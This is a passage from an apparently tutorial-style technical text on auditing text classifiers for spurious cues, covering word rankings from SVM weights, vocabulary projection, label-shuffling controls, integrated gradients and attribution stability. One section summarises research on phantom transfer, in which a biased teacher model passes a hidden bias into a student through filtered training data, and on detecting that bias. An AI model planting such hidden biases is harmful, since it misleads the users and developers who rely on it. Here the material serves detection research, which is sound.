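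A word can therefore rank high even if it never occurred in the training texts. The neural network of Arras and colleagues could likewise use unseen words such as "weightlessness". In an audit, "hosting" may rank near the top only because its embedding is similar to that of "host", a word from a header, so the procedure ends by counting how often the words occur in the training texts. The effect can also help, because a cluster of related words is easier to spot than a single word.

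Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, measured how much of a model such lists can capture. He trained convolutional networks on film reviews from IMDB. Their filters are sets of weights that the network applies to the embeddings of one or more neighbouring words. For each weight vector he listed the words with the highest dot products, such as "perfect", "brilliant" and "innocent". He then replaced the network with rules that check only whether the listed words occur:

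| Longest filter | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of the word rules |
|---|---|---|
| one word | 83.4% | 83.0% |
| three words | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| five words | 87.8% | 82.0% |

The rules perform nearly as well as the network that reads one word at a time. Wider filters improve the network but not the rules, so lists of single words don't capture what the network gains from word combinations.

The lists also contain some likely artefacts. One begins with "1", probably because reviewers write ratings such as "1 out of 10", and another includes the name of the film director Pasolini. Proper nouns make up 1.1% of the listed words for one-word filters and 8.5% for filters of up to five words.

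### Where the ranking breaks down

Transformers give a word a different vector in every sentence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) studied this in BERT and two other models. Ranjan's *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) cites the 2019 paper as finding that a single fixed vector per word can explain less than 5% of the variance in BERT's word representations.

If a transformer encoder averages its token vectors, a text's score is still an average of dot products. But the vector for "host" in that text also reflects the words around it and may be unlike the vector for "host" alone, so the ranking is only a rough guide to each word's contribution. Some encoders use the vector of the last token or of a special marker instead of an average, so the score is not a sum that can be divided among the words.

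A lone word is also an unusual input for an encoder that learned from whole sentences. Ranjan tested seven encoders on 999 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. On bare words, similarities from the commercial encoder voyage-3 had a correlation of −0.07 with the human ratings. Putting "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word raised the correlation to 0.587. For the open encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, the same phrase lowered the correlation from 0.536 to 0.510. An auditor should therefore run a similar test on the encoder in use before trusting a list of bare words. A prompt that helps also adds to every word's score, so the words can be compared with each other but not with the neutral point.

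Another option is to average the word's vectors across real sentences that contain it. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) recommends this over embedding words alone, which gives poor results on standard word-similarity tests. The drawback for an audit is that the averaged vector also contains information about neighbouring words. If "posting" always occurs beside "host" in posts about atheism, its rank partly reflects "host" and the other words around it.

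Developers often standardise embeddings before training by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation *sᵢ*. The SVM's weights then apply to the standardised values, so the auditor must divide each weight by *sᵢ* before comparing the weight vector with a word embedding. For example, two weights of 1 become 10 and 0.5 if the standard deviations are 0.1 and 2.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses embeddings into fewer numbers, needs a similar correction. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained linear SVMs on 64 principal components to separate rhetorical questions from genuine ones. If *P* is the matrix with one row per component and *μ* is the mean embedding, the SVM receives *z* = *P*(*x* − *μ*). Substituting this into the score gives

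*w_z*·*z* + *b* = (*Pᵀw_z*)·*x* + constant

so the weight vector in the original coordinates is *Pᵀw_z*. Putting the word embeddings through the same PCA would also work for dot products, because the constant is the same for every word. It can change the cosines.

A list of words would not reveal some artefacts, such as a preference for long paragraphs. Yao and colleagues derived one direction from tweets and another from Reddit comments, using the difference between the class averages, a simpler alternative to SVM weights. They then ranked the same Reddit paragraphs by each direction. The top 1% averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction. An auditor should therefore also compare the highest- and lowest-scoring training texts for length, layout and source.

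### Projecting the weights onto a model's vocabulary

If the SVM's input comes from inside a generative language model, the auditor can score words against the SVM's weight vector *w* without embedding them. The model computes a logit for each possible next token by multiplying its final internal state by an unembedding matrix *W_U*, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, multiplies another vector by the same matrix. When that vector is *w*, each token's score is the dot product of *w* and the token's column.

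*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, identifies the method's main weakness as its assumption that the vector lies in the same space as the output vocabulary. This is most plausible near the model's last layer. Implementation errors can also change the ranking. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, multiplies each number in its final state by a separate factor before applying the matrix. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) warns that omitting this step gives an incorrect projection. The factors range from about −0.1 to 82.5, so the omission could reorder the list completely.

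The method has worked well for toxicity. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to detect toxic comments from the last layer of GPT-2. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated this on four language models, and all the probes exceeded 91% accuracy. Most of the top-ranked tokens were swear words, although the list for Llama 3.1 also included "en", "kommen" and "iyah".

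Yang and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the probe's weight vector from the final-layer states as each model generated text. The average toxicity score of GPT-2's output fell from 0.545 to 0.310, and the other three models showed similar drops. This is good evidence that the direction is related to toxicity, but it does not rule out artefacts in the probe, because five or six tokens per model are too few to show whether, for example, the names of demographic groups appear further down the list.

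Other directions have been harder to interpret. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mapped steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its internal states, to words. The vectors for safe behaviour gave words for caution in several languages, but the vectors for the study's other tasks gave nothing interpretable.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which steps in a model's mathematical reasoning were necessary. Their main probes, small neural networks that read all layers at once, reached about 80% accuracy or more. The researchers also trained linear probes on single layers and projected the weights onto the vocabulary, but the resulting tokens made no sense for any model, dataset or layer. One layer's top tokens included "Haarlem",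 "Hughes" and "Cartoon".

The difference is probably because certain words are typical of toxic text, while no particular words mark a reasoning step as important. A meaningless list does not show that a classifier is free of artefacts, because the classifier may rely on something that no single token expresses.

### Controls for a list that looks meaningful

People easily find themes in lists, even when the themes are accidental. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. Within one dataset, these sentences often suggested a clear concept, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different concept for the same neuron. An auditor therefore needs to know what the word list would look like if there were no real theme to find.

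One check is to shuffle the training labels, refit the SVM and rank the words again. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a related measure for probes called selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. In one two-class task in *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%, while the average for shuffled labels was between 49.8% and 50.2%.

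For a word list, the auditor can repeat the shuffle a hundred times and record each word's cosine every time. Subtracting the average of these from the real cosine and dividing by their standard deviation shows how unusual the real value is. Suppose two words average zero over the shuffles. One has a real cosine of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and the other has 0.20 and 0.05. The first ranks higher on the raw list, but it is only 2.1 standard deviations from its average, compared with 4 for the second. RDocumentation's *textProjection* describes a similar method that gives each word a p-value from 10,000 random permutations by default, although its direction comes from averaged group embeddings instead of an SVM.

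Random directions are a second control, and they can produce different results from shuffled labels. Even with shuffled labels, an SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training embeddings, so it tends to follow the directions in which those embeddings vary, unlike a random vector. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs both controls and finds that they differ more in spread than in average. It therefore measures each result against the spread of the relevant control.

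Shuffling labels within groups can expose artefacts, such as text length, that have no matching word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed internal states in a chain of reasoning. The probes could have relied on a state's position in the chain, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. To check whether a text classifier relies on length, an auditor can shuffle labels only among texts of similar length. An SVM trained on these shuffled labels can learn from length but not from content. If it is nearly as accurate as the real SVM, length explains most of the real SVM's success.

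Finally, the auditor should repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, using a different sample of the training texts each time. Changing only the training algorithm's seed is a weak test, because a linear SVM has essentially one best solution for a given dataset. Changing the type of linear classifier may also reveal little. Yao and colleagues found that SVMs and logistic regression gave almost identical directions on the same data, with cosines close to 1. Directions from their two datasets had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.4, even though a direction from one dataset still separated the classes fairly well in the other. A second dataset for the same task is therefore a much better check on which words are relevant to the task.

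### Naming a hidden bias from the nearest words

*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) has the best figures on how often nearby words identify a hidden pattern. It ranks words by similarity to the embedding of a dataset, not the weight vector of an SVM, so its success rates do not carry over directly. In phantom transfer, a "teacher" language model with a bias, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, writes answers to ordinary prompts. A "student" model trained on those answers picks up the bias, even after a filter removes every explicit reference to the subject.

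Jürß and Liò embedded each answer, subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the dataset. From a list of several hundred terms, they took the 20 words with the highest cosine similarity to this average. They counted a bias as identified if at least one of the 20 words was related to it.

Some words are similar to almost everything, a problem called hubness. To correct for it, Jürß and Liò subtracted each word's average similarity to a set of other datasets. The true positive rate below is how often the 20 words matched the dataset's actual bias, and the false positive rate is how often they matched a bias it did not have. The Matthews correlation coefficient accounts for both missed biases and false matches. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result.

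| Source of the unbiased answers | Correction for hubs | True positives | False positives | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the teacher model without its bias | no | 90% | 26% | 0.52 |
| the teacher model without its bias | yes | 97% | 7% | 0.83 |
| other models | no | 57% | 11% | 0.46 |
| other models | yes | 25% | 2% | 0.37 |

The method works very well when an unbiased version of the same teacher is available, and much less well otherwise, partly because the embeddings also pick up each model's style. For the bias towards the United Kingdom, one version of the method gave "telly", "bloke" and "Brits" when the teacher was GPT-4.1, but "Enjoy", "Celebrate" and "Welcome" when it was Qwen3-14B. An SVM has the same problem if its two classes come from different sources, since words that reflect differences in style can fill the list.

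Even the successful lists often pointed only to a broad category. Words such as "spirituality" and "religion" appeared for a bias towards Catholicism, and the method sometimes confused Reagan with Stalin, or New York with the United Kingdom. The tests were also easier than a typical audit, because every answer in a dataset came from the biased teacher and each dataset had only one bias.

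## Integrated gradients over a transformer's token embeddings

A transformer has no word weights to read, so attribution methods take one text at a time and give each token an attribution score. The score is meant to measure how much the token contributed to the model's output on that text. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients, one of the most widely used methods, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They tried it on a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a number, but the network also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

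### Gradients at the embedding layer

The gradient of a model's output measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is the weight vector for every text, while a neural network's gradient differs from text to text.

A gradient only makes sense for inputs that can change by small amounts, which tokens can't do. A transformer receives each token as a position in its vocabulary, and moving from position 2,003 to 2,004 swaps one word for an unrelated one. In their lecture slides *Propagation-based explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) call small changes "meaningless" for discrete features. But the model first looks up each token's embedding, and the numbers in an embedding can change gradually, so auditors treat the embeddings as the input. With 768 numbers per token, a text of 20 tokens has 15,360 inputs, and the gradient has one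 value for each.

The simplest score is gradient times input, which multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products. Covert and Lee explain it as an estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate assumes that the output would keep changing at its current rate as the input shrinks to zero, which is true of a linear model but often false of a neural network.

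The estimate is worst when the output is saturated, meaning that it no longer responds to small changes in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives *x* a score of 0, although *x* alone raised the output to 1. Similarly, if a header has pushed a text classifier's probability of "atheism" to 0.999, the gradient of that probability can be close to zero for the header's tokens.

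### The formula and its axioms

Integrated gradients looks at the whole route to the prediction instead of only its end. The route starts at a baseline *x′*, a reference input that stands for absent information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input *x*. The score of the *i*-th input number is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ*] dα

where *F* is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The integral is the average gradient along the line. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

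In practice, a Riemann sum replaces the integral with an average over *m* evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(*x*) ≈ (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × (1/*m*) Σₖ [∂*F*(*x′* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ*], for *k* = 1 to *m*

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out that the plain gradient method is a special case of integrated gradients with one point and a baseline of zeros.

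Sundararajan and colleagues justify the formula by axioms, properties that they think any attribution method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the text and the baseline differ in one input and the outputs differ, that input gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however they work inside.
- Completeness: the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*).

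Gradient times input fails the first, as the saturated example shows. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one input differs, it must account for the entire difference in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. If the probability rises by 0.8 and a token scores 0.2, the method assigns a quarter of the rise to that token.

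Integrated gradients also satisfies linearity, so if a classifier averages the outputs of several models, each input's score is the average of its scores in those models. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) considers this desirable for ensembles.

Among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients is the only one that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. This is a weaker reason to prefer it than it seems, because methods outside that class can give different scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first is smaller all along the straight path. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of introducing the inputs,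 gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

The axioms also leave open which baseline represents missing text, and whether the points along the line mean anything to a language model.

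### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier checks a text for two header words. The feature *x₁* is 1 if the first word occurs and *x₂* is 1 if the second does, and the probability of the label is

*F* = sigmoid(4*x₁* + *x₂* − 2), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

The probability is 0.119 with neither word and 0.953 with both, a rise of 0.833. The gradient for each word is its weight, 4 or 1, times *F*(1 − *F*). The average of *F*(1 − *F*) along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 0.167, so the integrated gradients scores are 0.667 and 0.167. Gradient times input uses only the value at the end of the line, where *F*(1 − *F*) has dropped to 0.045.

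| Method | Score of *x₁* | Score of *x₂* | Sum | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients, probability | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| the same with only five points | 0.635 | 0.159 | 0.793 | 0.833 |
| gradient times input, probability | 0.181 | 0.045 | 0.226 | 0.833 |
| integrated gradients, logit | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Gradient times input accounts for only 27% of the rise, but it still ranks the two words correctly because a single sigmoid shrinks both gradients by the same factor. In a transformer, the effects of different tokens can level off at different points, so saturation can also change the ranking.

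With five points, the Riemann sum falls about 5% short of the true change. With fifty, the shortfall is 0.4%.

In the last row, the logit, 4*x₁* + *x₂* − 2, is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the scores equal the weights. For any linear model with a baseline of zero, the score is the weight times the feature's value. Horn and colleagues ranked words by this same product, so their weight-based check and integrated gradients give the same scores for these models.

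### The procedure for a transformer

1. Choose the output to explain, either the logit or the probability of a label.
2. Choose a baseline embedding and put it in place of every token's embedding, except for the special markers that the model adds to every text.
3. Calculate *m* evenly spaced points between the baseline and the real embeddings.
4. Run the model on each point and calculate the gradient of the chosen output.
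5. Average the gradients over the points.
6. Multiply each average by the difference between the real number and the baseline's number.
7. Add up the products within each token, then add up the scores of tokens that belong to the same word.
8. Check that the scores add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline. If they don't, use more points.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 points to explain a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals.

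A correct sum shows that the integration is accurate, but not that the right words score highest. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), raising the number of points from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier reduced the average error in the sum from 0.304 to 0.055. Comprehensiveness, which is how far the probability of the predicted label drops when the highest-scoring 20% of words are removed, rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

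Step 7 matters because transformers often split words. RoBERTa splits "unmotivated" into three tokens, and Aghababaei and colleagues add their scores to get one for the word, which keeps the total unchanged. To display the scores, they hide punctuation and below-average scores, and set to zero any score that goes against the overall prediction. This suits readers who want to see where a text expresses agency, but an auditor should keep the raw scores, since punctuation may be the artefact.

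Some tools take the length of each token's vector of products instead of adding the products up, which loses the sign. Suppose one token has the products 0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, and another has −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Their sums are 0.1 and −0.4, so the first pushes weakly towards the label and the second pushes more strongly against it. Their lengths are 0.59 and 0.24, so the first now looks stronger and both seem to support the label. Lengths don't satisfy completeness either, so the check in step 8 no longer works.

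Such details can change the answer to an auditor's question. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one sentence from a film review. The token "eastwood" got the highest score from the length of the plain gradient, the lowest from gradient times input and from LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relies on names could not tell from these scores whether the sentence supports that suspicion.

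### Logit or probability

The probability of a label depends on the logits of all the labels. If a word lowers the logit for "Christianity" without changing the logit for "atheism", it raises the probability of "atheism". Scores for the "atheism" logit would miss that word, but scores for the probability would include it. Another solution is to explain the difference between the two logits, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) did for a sentiment classifier in *XAI for Transformers*.

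Probabilities also have a drawback, because they are flat near 0 and 1. The scores therefore come mainly from the part of the line where the model switches from one label to the other, and that part may contain few of the points.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, used their own variant of the method to compare attributions calculated from logits and from probabilities on images. Logits did worse for all nine combinations of dataset and network. But their test tracked the model's confidence as they added and removed pixels, so it may favour attributions calculated from probabilities. The result is also weak evidence about text. An auditor can calculate both sets of attributions and look into any word that ranks high in only one.

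### What counts as missing text

A black image is a natural baseline for a network that recognises objects. Text has no such obvious choice, and researchers use several:

| Baseline | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| zeros | training tends to give unimportant words short vectors | matches no real token |
| padding, the token that fills up short texts | familiar and easy to apply | its embedding is untrained, so it may lie close to a real word |
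| mask, the token that hides words during pretraining | the model has learned to read it as a missing word | some models have no mask token |
| average of all embeddings | lies in the middle of the vocabulary | matches no real token |

The baseline's distance from a word's embedding affects that word's score because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. If the padding embedding were almost the same as the embedding of "host", "host" would usually score close to zero, however much the model relied on it.

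The baseline's output matters too, because the scores add up to the difference between it and the output for the actual input. If a classifier gives an empty baseline a 0.90 probability of being toxic and gives the actual comment 0.95, the scores add up to only 0.05 and don't explain why the model already leans towards "toxic" at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores account for nearly the whole output.

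The argument for the mask token is strongest when masking was central to the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which is trained to predict masked tokens at every position. Models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent, and the paper warns that zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. Anyone auditing a classifier built on such a model therefore has to choose a baseline that the model was never trained to treat as missing text.

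Experiments have given conflicting results about which baseline is best. Enguehard tested three transformers on three sets of film reviews, and replacing the padding baseline with the mask raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients in all nine cases. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, comprehensiveness on the sentences of the SST-2 dataset rose from 0.251 to 0.445. But when Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines with their agency model, the mask was the worst on all four of their datasets, although the differences were small. They chose zeros, partly because the output for that baseline was closest to zero at most text lengths.

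The two studies used different tasks and models, and Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, so neither result is conclusive for a new classifier. Both also rely on deleting words, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned that an output may drop after a deletion simply because the model was not trained on such inputs. It is safest to run at least two baselines and focus on words that score high with all of them.

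### Paths that stay closer to real text

The point halfway between the mask embedding and the embedding of "good" corresponds to no word, and the model never received anything like it in training, so the gradient there may have little to do with how the model treats real text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that passes close to real words. Their method starts at the word's embedding and searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor word. It then adjusts any coordinate of the anchor's embedding that does not lie between the corresponding coordinates of the word and the baseline. The method repeats these steps from the anchor, moving towards the baseline.

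Using a padding baseline, Sanyal and Ren reported better results than integrated gradients for eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. They also measured log-odds, the change in the logarithm of the predicted label's probability after masking the top words, for which lower is better. For DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, the straight line scored −0.446, a path through randomly chosen words −0.834, and their best path −0.878, so most of the gain does not seem to depend on choosing the anchors well. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead places evenly spaced points on the straight line first and then looks for the nearest word to each.

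Enguehard identified a different problem with changing all the words at once. Even if every point were close to a real word, the words together might form a sentence with another meaning. His sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding and keeps the others fixed. The table shows the three methods' comprehensiveness on SST-2, where higher is better.

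| Model | Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| DistilBERT | discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| DistilBERT | sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | integrated gradients | 0.227 | 0.405 |
| RoBERTa | discretized | 0.249 | 0.263 |
| RoBERTa | sequential | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| BERT | integrated gradients | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| BERT | discretized | 0.292 | 0.287 |
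| BERT | sequential | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Discretized paths perform better than the straight line with the padding baseline but worse with the mask baseline. The advantage that Sanyal and Ren found therefore depends on the baseline, and changing the baseline improved the original method more than changing the path did.

The sequential method has the highest figures, but a simpler calculation gives the same word scores. Completeness holds for each word separately, so a word's total before rescaling is

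*F*(text) − *F*(text with that word masked)

An auditor can calculate this without gradients by running the model once on the full text and once with the word masked. It also helps explain the good results, since comprehensiveness measures how much the model's prediction changes when words are removed.

Masking one word at a time can miss artefacts when either of two words is enough to produce the label. Suppose the output is min(1, *x₁* + *x₂*), where *x₁* and *x₂* represent two header words, and a text contains both. Masking either word leaves the output at 1, so this method gives both a score of 0, while integrated gradients gives each 0.5. This is likely to happen in practice because header words such as "posting" and "host" tend to occur together.

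The sequential method is also slow because it needs a separate path for every word. Enguehard needed about five days to score 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT on a single graphics card. Aghababaei and colleagues, who used a baseline of zeros, found that it was at least ten times slower than integrated gradients and better only on comprehensiveness for texts of up to ten tokens.

Spectral integrated gradients, the variant by Kim and colleagues, uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the input and the baseline into components, then adds the largest first. A setting called the overlap controls how strictly the components are added one after another. At an overlap of 1, the path is the usual straight line. In an image, the large components tend to be outlines and the small ones texture. The method clearly outperformed integrated gradients on photographs.

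Kim and colleagues also tested it on 500 texts per setting. Their score was the model's confidence as important tokens are added minus its confidence as they are removed, so higher is better.

| Method | SST-2, DistilBERT | SST-2, BERT-base | IMDB, BERT-base | IMDB, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient times input | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.195 |
| integrated gradients | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.228 | 0.162 |
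| spectral, overlap 0.1 | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.159 | 0.175 |
| spectral, overlap 0.9 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.164 |

Strict ordering made the results worse in three of the four settings, and the method only matched integrated gradients when its path was almost straight. The largest components of a matrix of token embeddings apparently don't correspond to the gist of a sentence. In the fourth setting, plain gradient times input beat every other method, so integrating isn't guaranteed to help for every model.

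### Attention and layer normalisation

Ali and colleagues traced a further problem with gradient times input in transformers to two of the architecture's components. They start from conservation, a stricter form of completeness that requires the total score to stay the same as it passes back through each layer.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers that go in leaves the result almost unchanged. Gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking the input to zero, and since shrinking has hardly any effect here, the total score almost vanishes:

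total score of inputs = [1 − Var/(ε + Var)] × total score of outputs

Var is the variance of the inputs, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel out, so the scores are no longer shares of the output.

An attention head calculates a weighted average of token embeddings, *yⱼ* = Σᵢ *pᵢⱼxᵢ*. The weights *pᵢⱼ* also depend on the embeddings, so gradient times input counts both the embeddings' direct effect and their effect through the weights. The effect through the weights adds a term that breaks conservation, so the total attribution changes as it passes back through the head, and some heads get too much or too little of the score.

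Ali and colleagues propose a simple fix derived from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method. They treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants, fixed at their values for the text in question. Both steps are then linear, and ordinary gradient times input nearly conserves the total. To test the fix, they replaced every token with an "unknown" token, restored the real ones from highest to lowest score, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct label recovered. Faster recovery indicates better attribution scores.

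| Data | Gradient times input | Attention fixed | Normalisation fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 sentences | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| tweets, emotions | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |

Using both fixes improved the results on all seven text datasets, and most of the gain came from layer normalisation.

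Integrated gradients averages the true gradients of the whole model, so with enough points its scores add up as completeness requires, without this repair. The table does not include integrated gradients, so these results don't show which of the two methods ranks words better. The repaired method takes much less computation, with one gradient calculation per text instead of dozens or hundreds, which matters for an audit of many thousands of texts.

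A method that holds the attention weights constant leaves out any influence a word has on the prediction by drawing attention towards or away from other words. The scores can also depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function, and layer-wise relevance propagation gave them different scores.

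## From highlighted words in single texts to patterns across a dataset

If "host" scores highest in one newsgroup post, the classifier may rely on that word everywhere, or only when it occurs with certain other words. The score may also change if developers retrain the classifier. To find out what a classifier relies on across a dataset, an auditor has to score many texts and combine the results into one ranked list per label, like the one from a linear classifier.

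### Averaging the scores

The simplest summary of a word is its average score over the texts with a given label, but scores from different texts are on different scales. With integrated gradients, the total score tends to be similar in long and short texts, so words in long texts get smaller scores on average. Dividing every score by the text's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared scores, reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. If two texts have the same total score, spread evenly over 100 words in one and 400 in the other, their original word scores differ fourfold. After the division, the scores are 0.1 and 0.05, which is still a twofold difference.

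A word's average score also depends on which occurrences are counted. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, studied a BERT classifier that predicts which of two Swedish parties a parliamentary speech comes from. They used LIME to find the ten most important words in each correctly classified speech and added up each word's scores. They then divided each total by the number of times the word occurs in all the speeches, including those where it was not in the top ten. This ranks common words lower, and they set a minimum frequency to remove words that occur in only one or two speeches.

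For the Moderates, the centre-right party, the top words translate as "left-wing government" and "poverty alleviation", and the bottom ones as "as" and "one". Saynova and colleagues had deleted party names and references to politicians, because naming an opponent reveals the speaker's party. "Left-wing government" seems to be a similar cue that the filter missed. The researchers also print a few words of context around each top word, which helps an auditor notice such cases.

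### Words that stay important after retraining

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, tested how much of such a list survives retraining. They used 38,760 web texts labelled by register, or type of writing, such as how-to guides, opinion and song lyrics. Their method has six steps:

1. Split the texts at random, with two thirds for training and one third for validation.
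2. Fine-tune XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, on the training part.
3. Calculate integrated gradients for the validation texts that the classifier labels correctly.
4. Add up the scores within each token and divide by the text's L2 norm. A word made of several tokens gets the highest of their scores.
5. Select the 20 top words in each text and average each word's scores for each label.
6. Repeat everything 100 times. Keep the words selected in more than 70% of the runs, and drop any that occur in fewer than five texts.

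Without the last step, the lists were mostly noise. For informational descriptions, the ten words with the highest averages included "lollies", "verdant" and "gerald". The ten averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, but nine of the words were selected in only one run out of 100. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th with an average of 0.56 and was selected in 98% of the runs. To collect 100 stable words for a register, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

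Part of this instability comes from rare words. A word that occurs in a single text appears in the validation third in only about 33 of 100 runs, so it can't pass the 70% threshold even if it scores highly every time. Rönnqvist and colleagues also trained linear SVMs on the same splits. The SVMs selected their top 100 stable words in 92% of runs on average, compared with 74% for the transformer. This comparison somewhat favours the SVMs, because they selected 1,000 words per register in each run and ignored very rare words from the start.

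A stable word can still be an artefact, because every run uses the same collection of texts. The stable words for lyrics include "lyricsmode", the name of a lyrics website, and those for narrative include "wordpress" and "flickr". "Thursday" was selected for opinion in 98% of the runs. The filter removes words that become important by chance in some training runs, but an auditor still has to look for words that reflect how the texts were collected.

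Stability also varies between labels. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seed. The training sentences contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. They compared 100 equally accurate models using layer-wise relevance propagation, and each model's scores correlated almost perfectly with the average of the others. They then replaced "James" with random words, so the label depended only on whether "John" appeared. For sentences without "John", the correlation fell to about 0.7. Attribution methods can score only the words that are present, so they have nothing definite to highlight when the cue is a missing word. If only the atheism posts carry a header, it should show up clearly in the list for atheism, but the list for Christianity may be unstable.

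Words that tend to occur together cause further instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT on SST-2 with five seeds and compared the attribution rankings of neighbouring tokens. Between runs, 14.5% of the pairs changed order, which the paper attributes to correlated features. The share was the same after three passes through the training data as after one. As with linear weights, adding up the scores of all the words in a header is safer than comparing them one by one.

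### Weighting words by how specific they are

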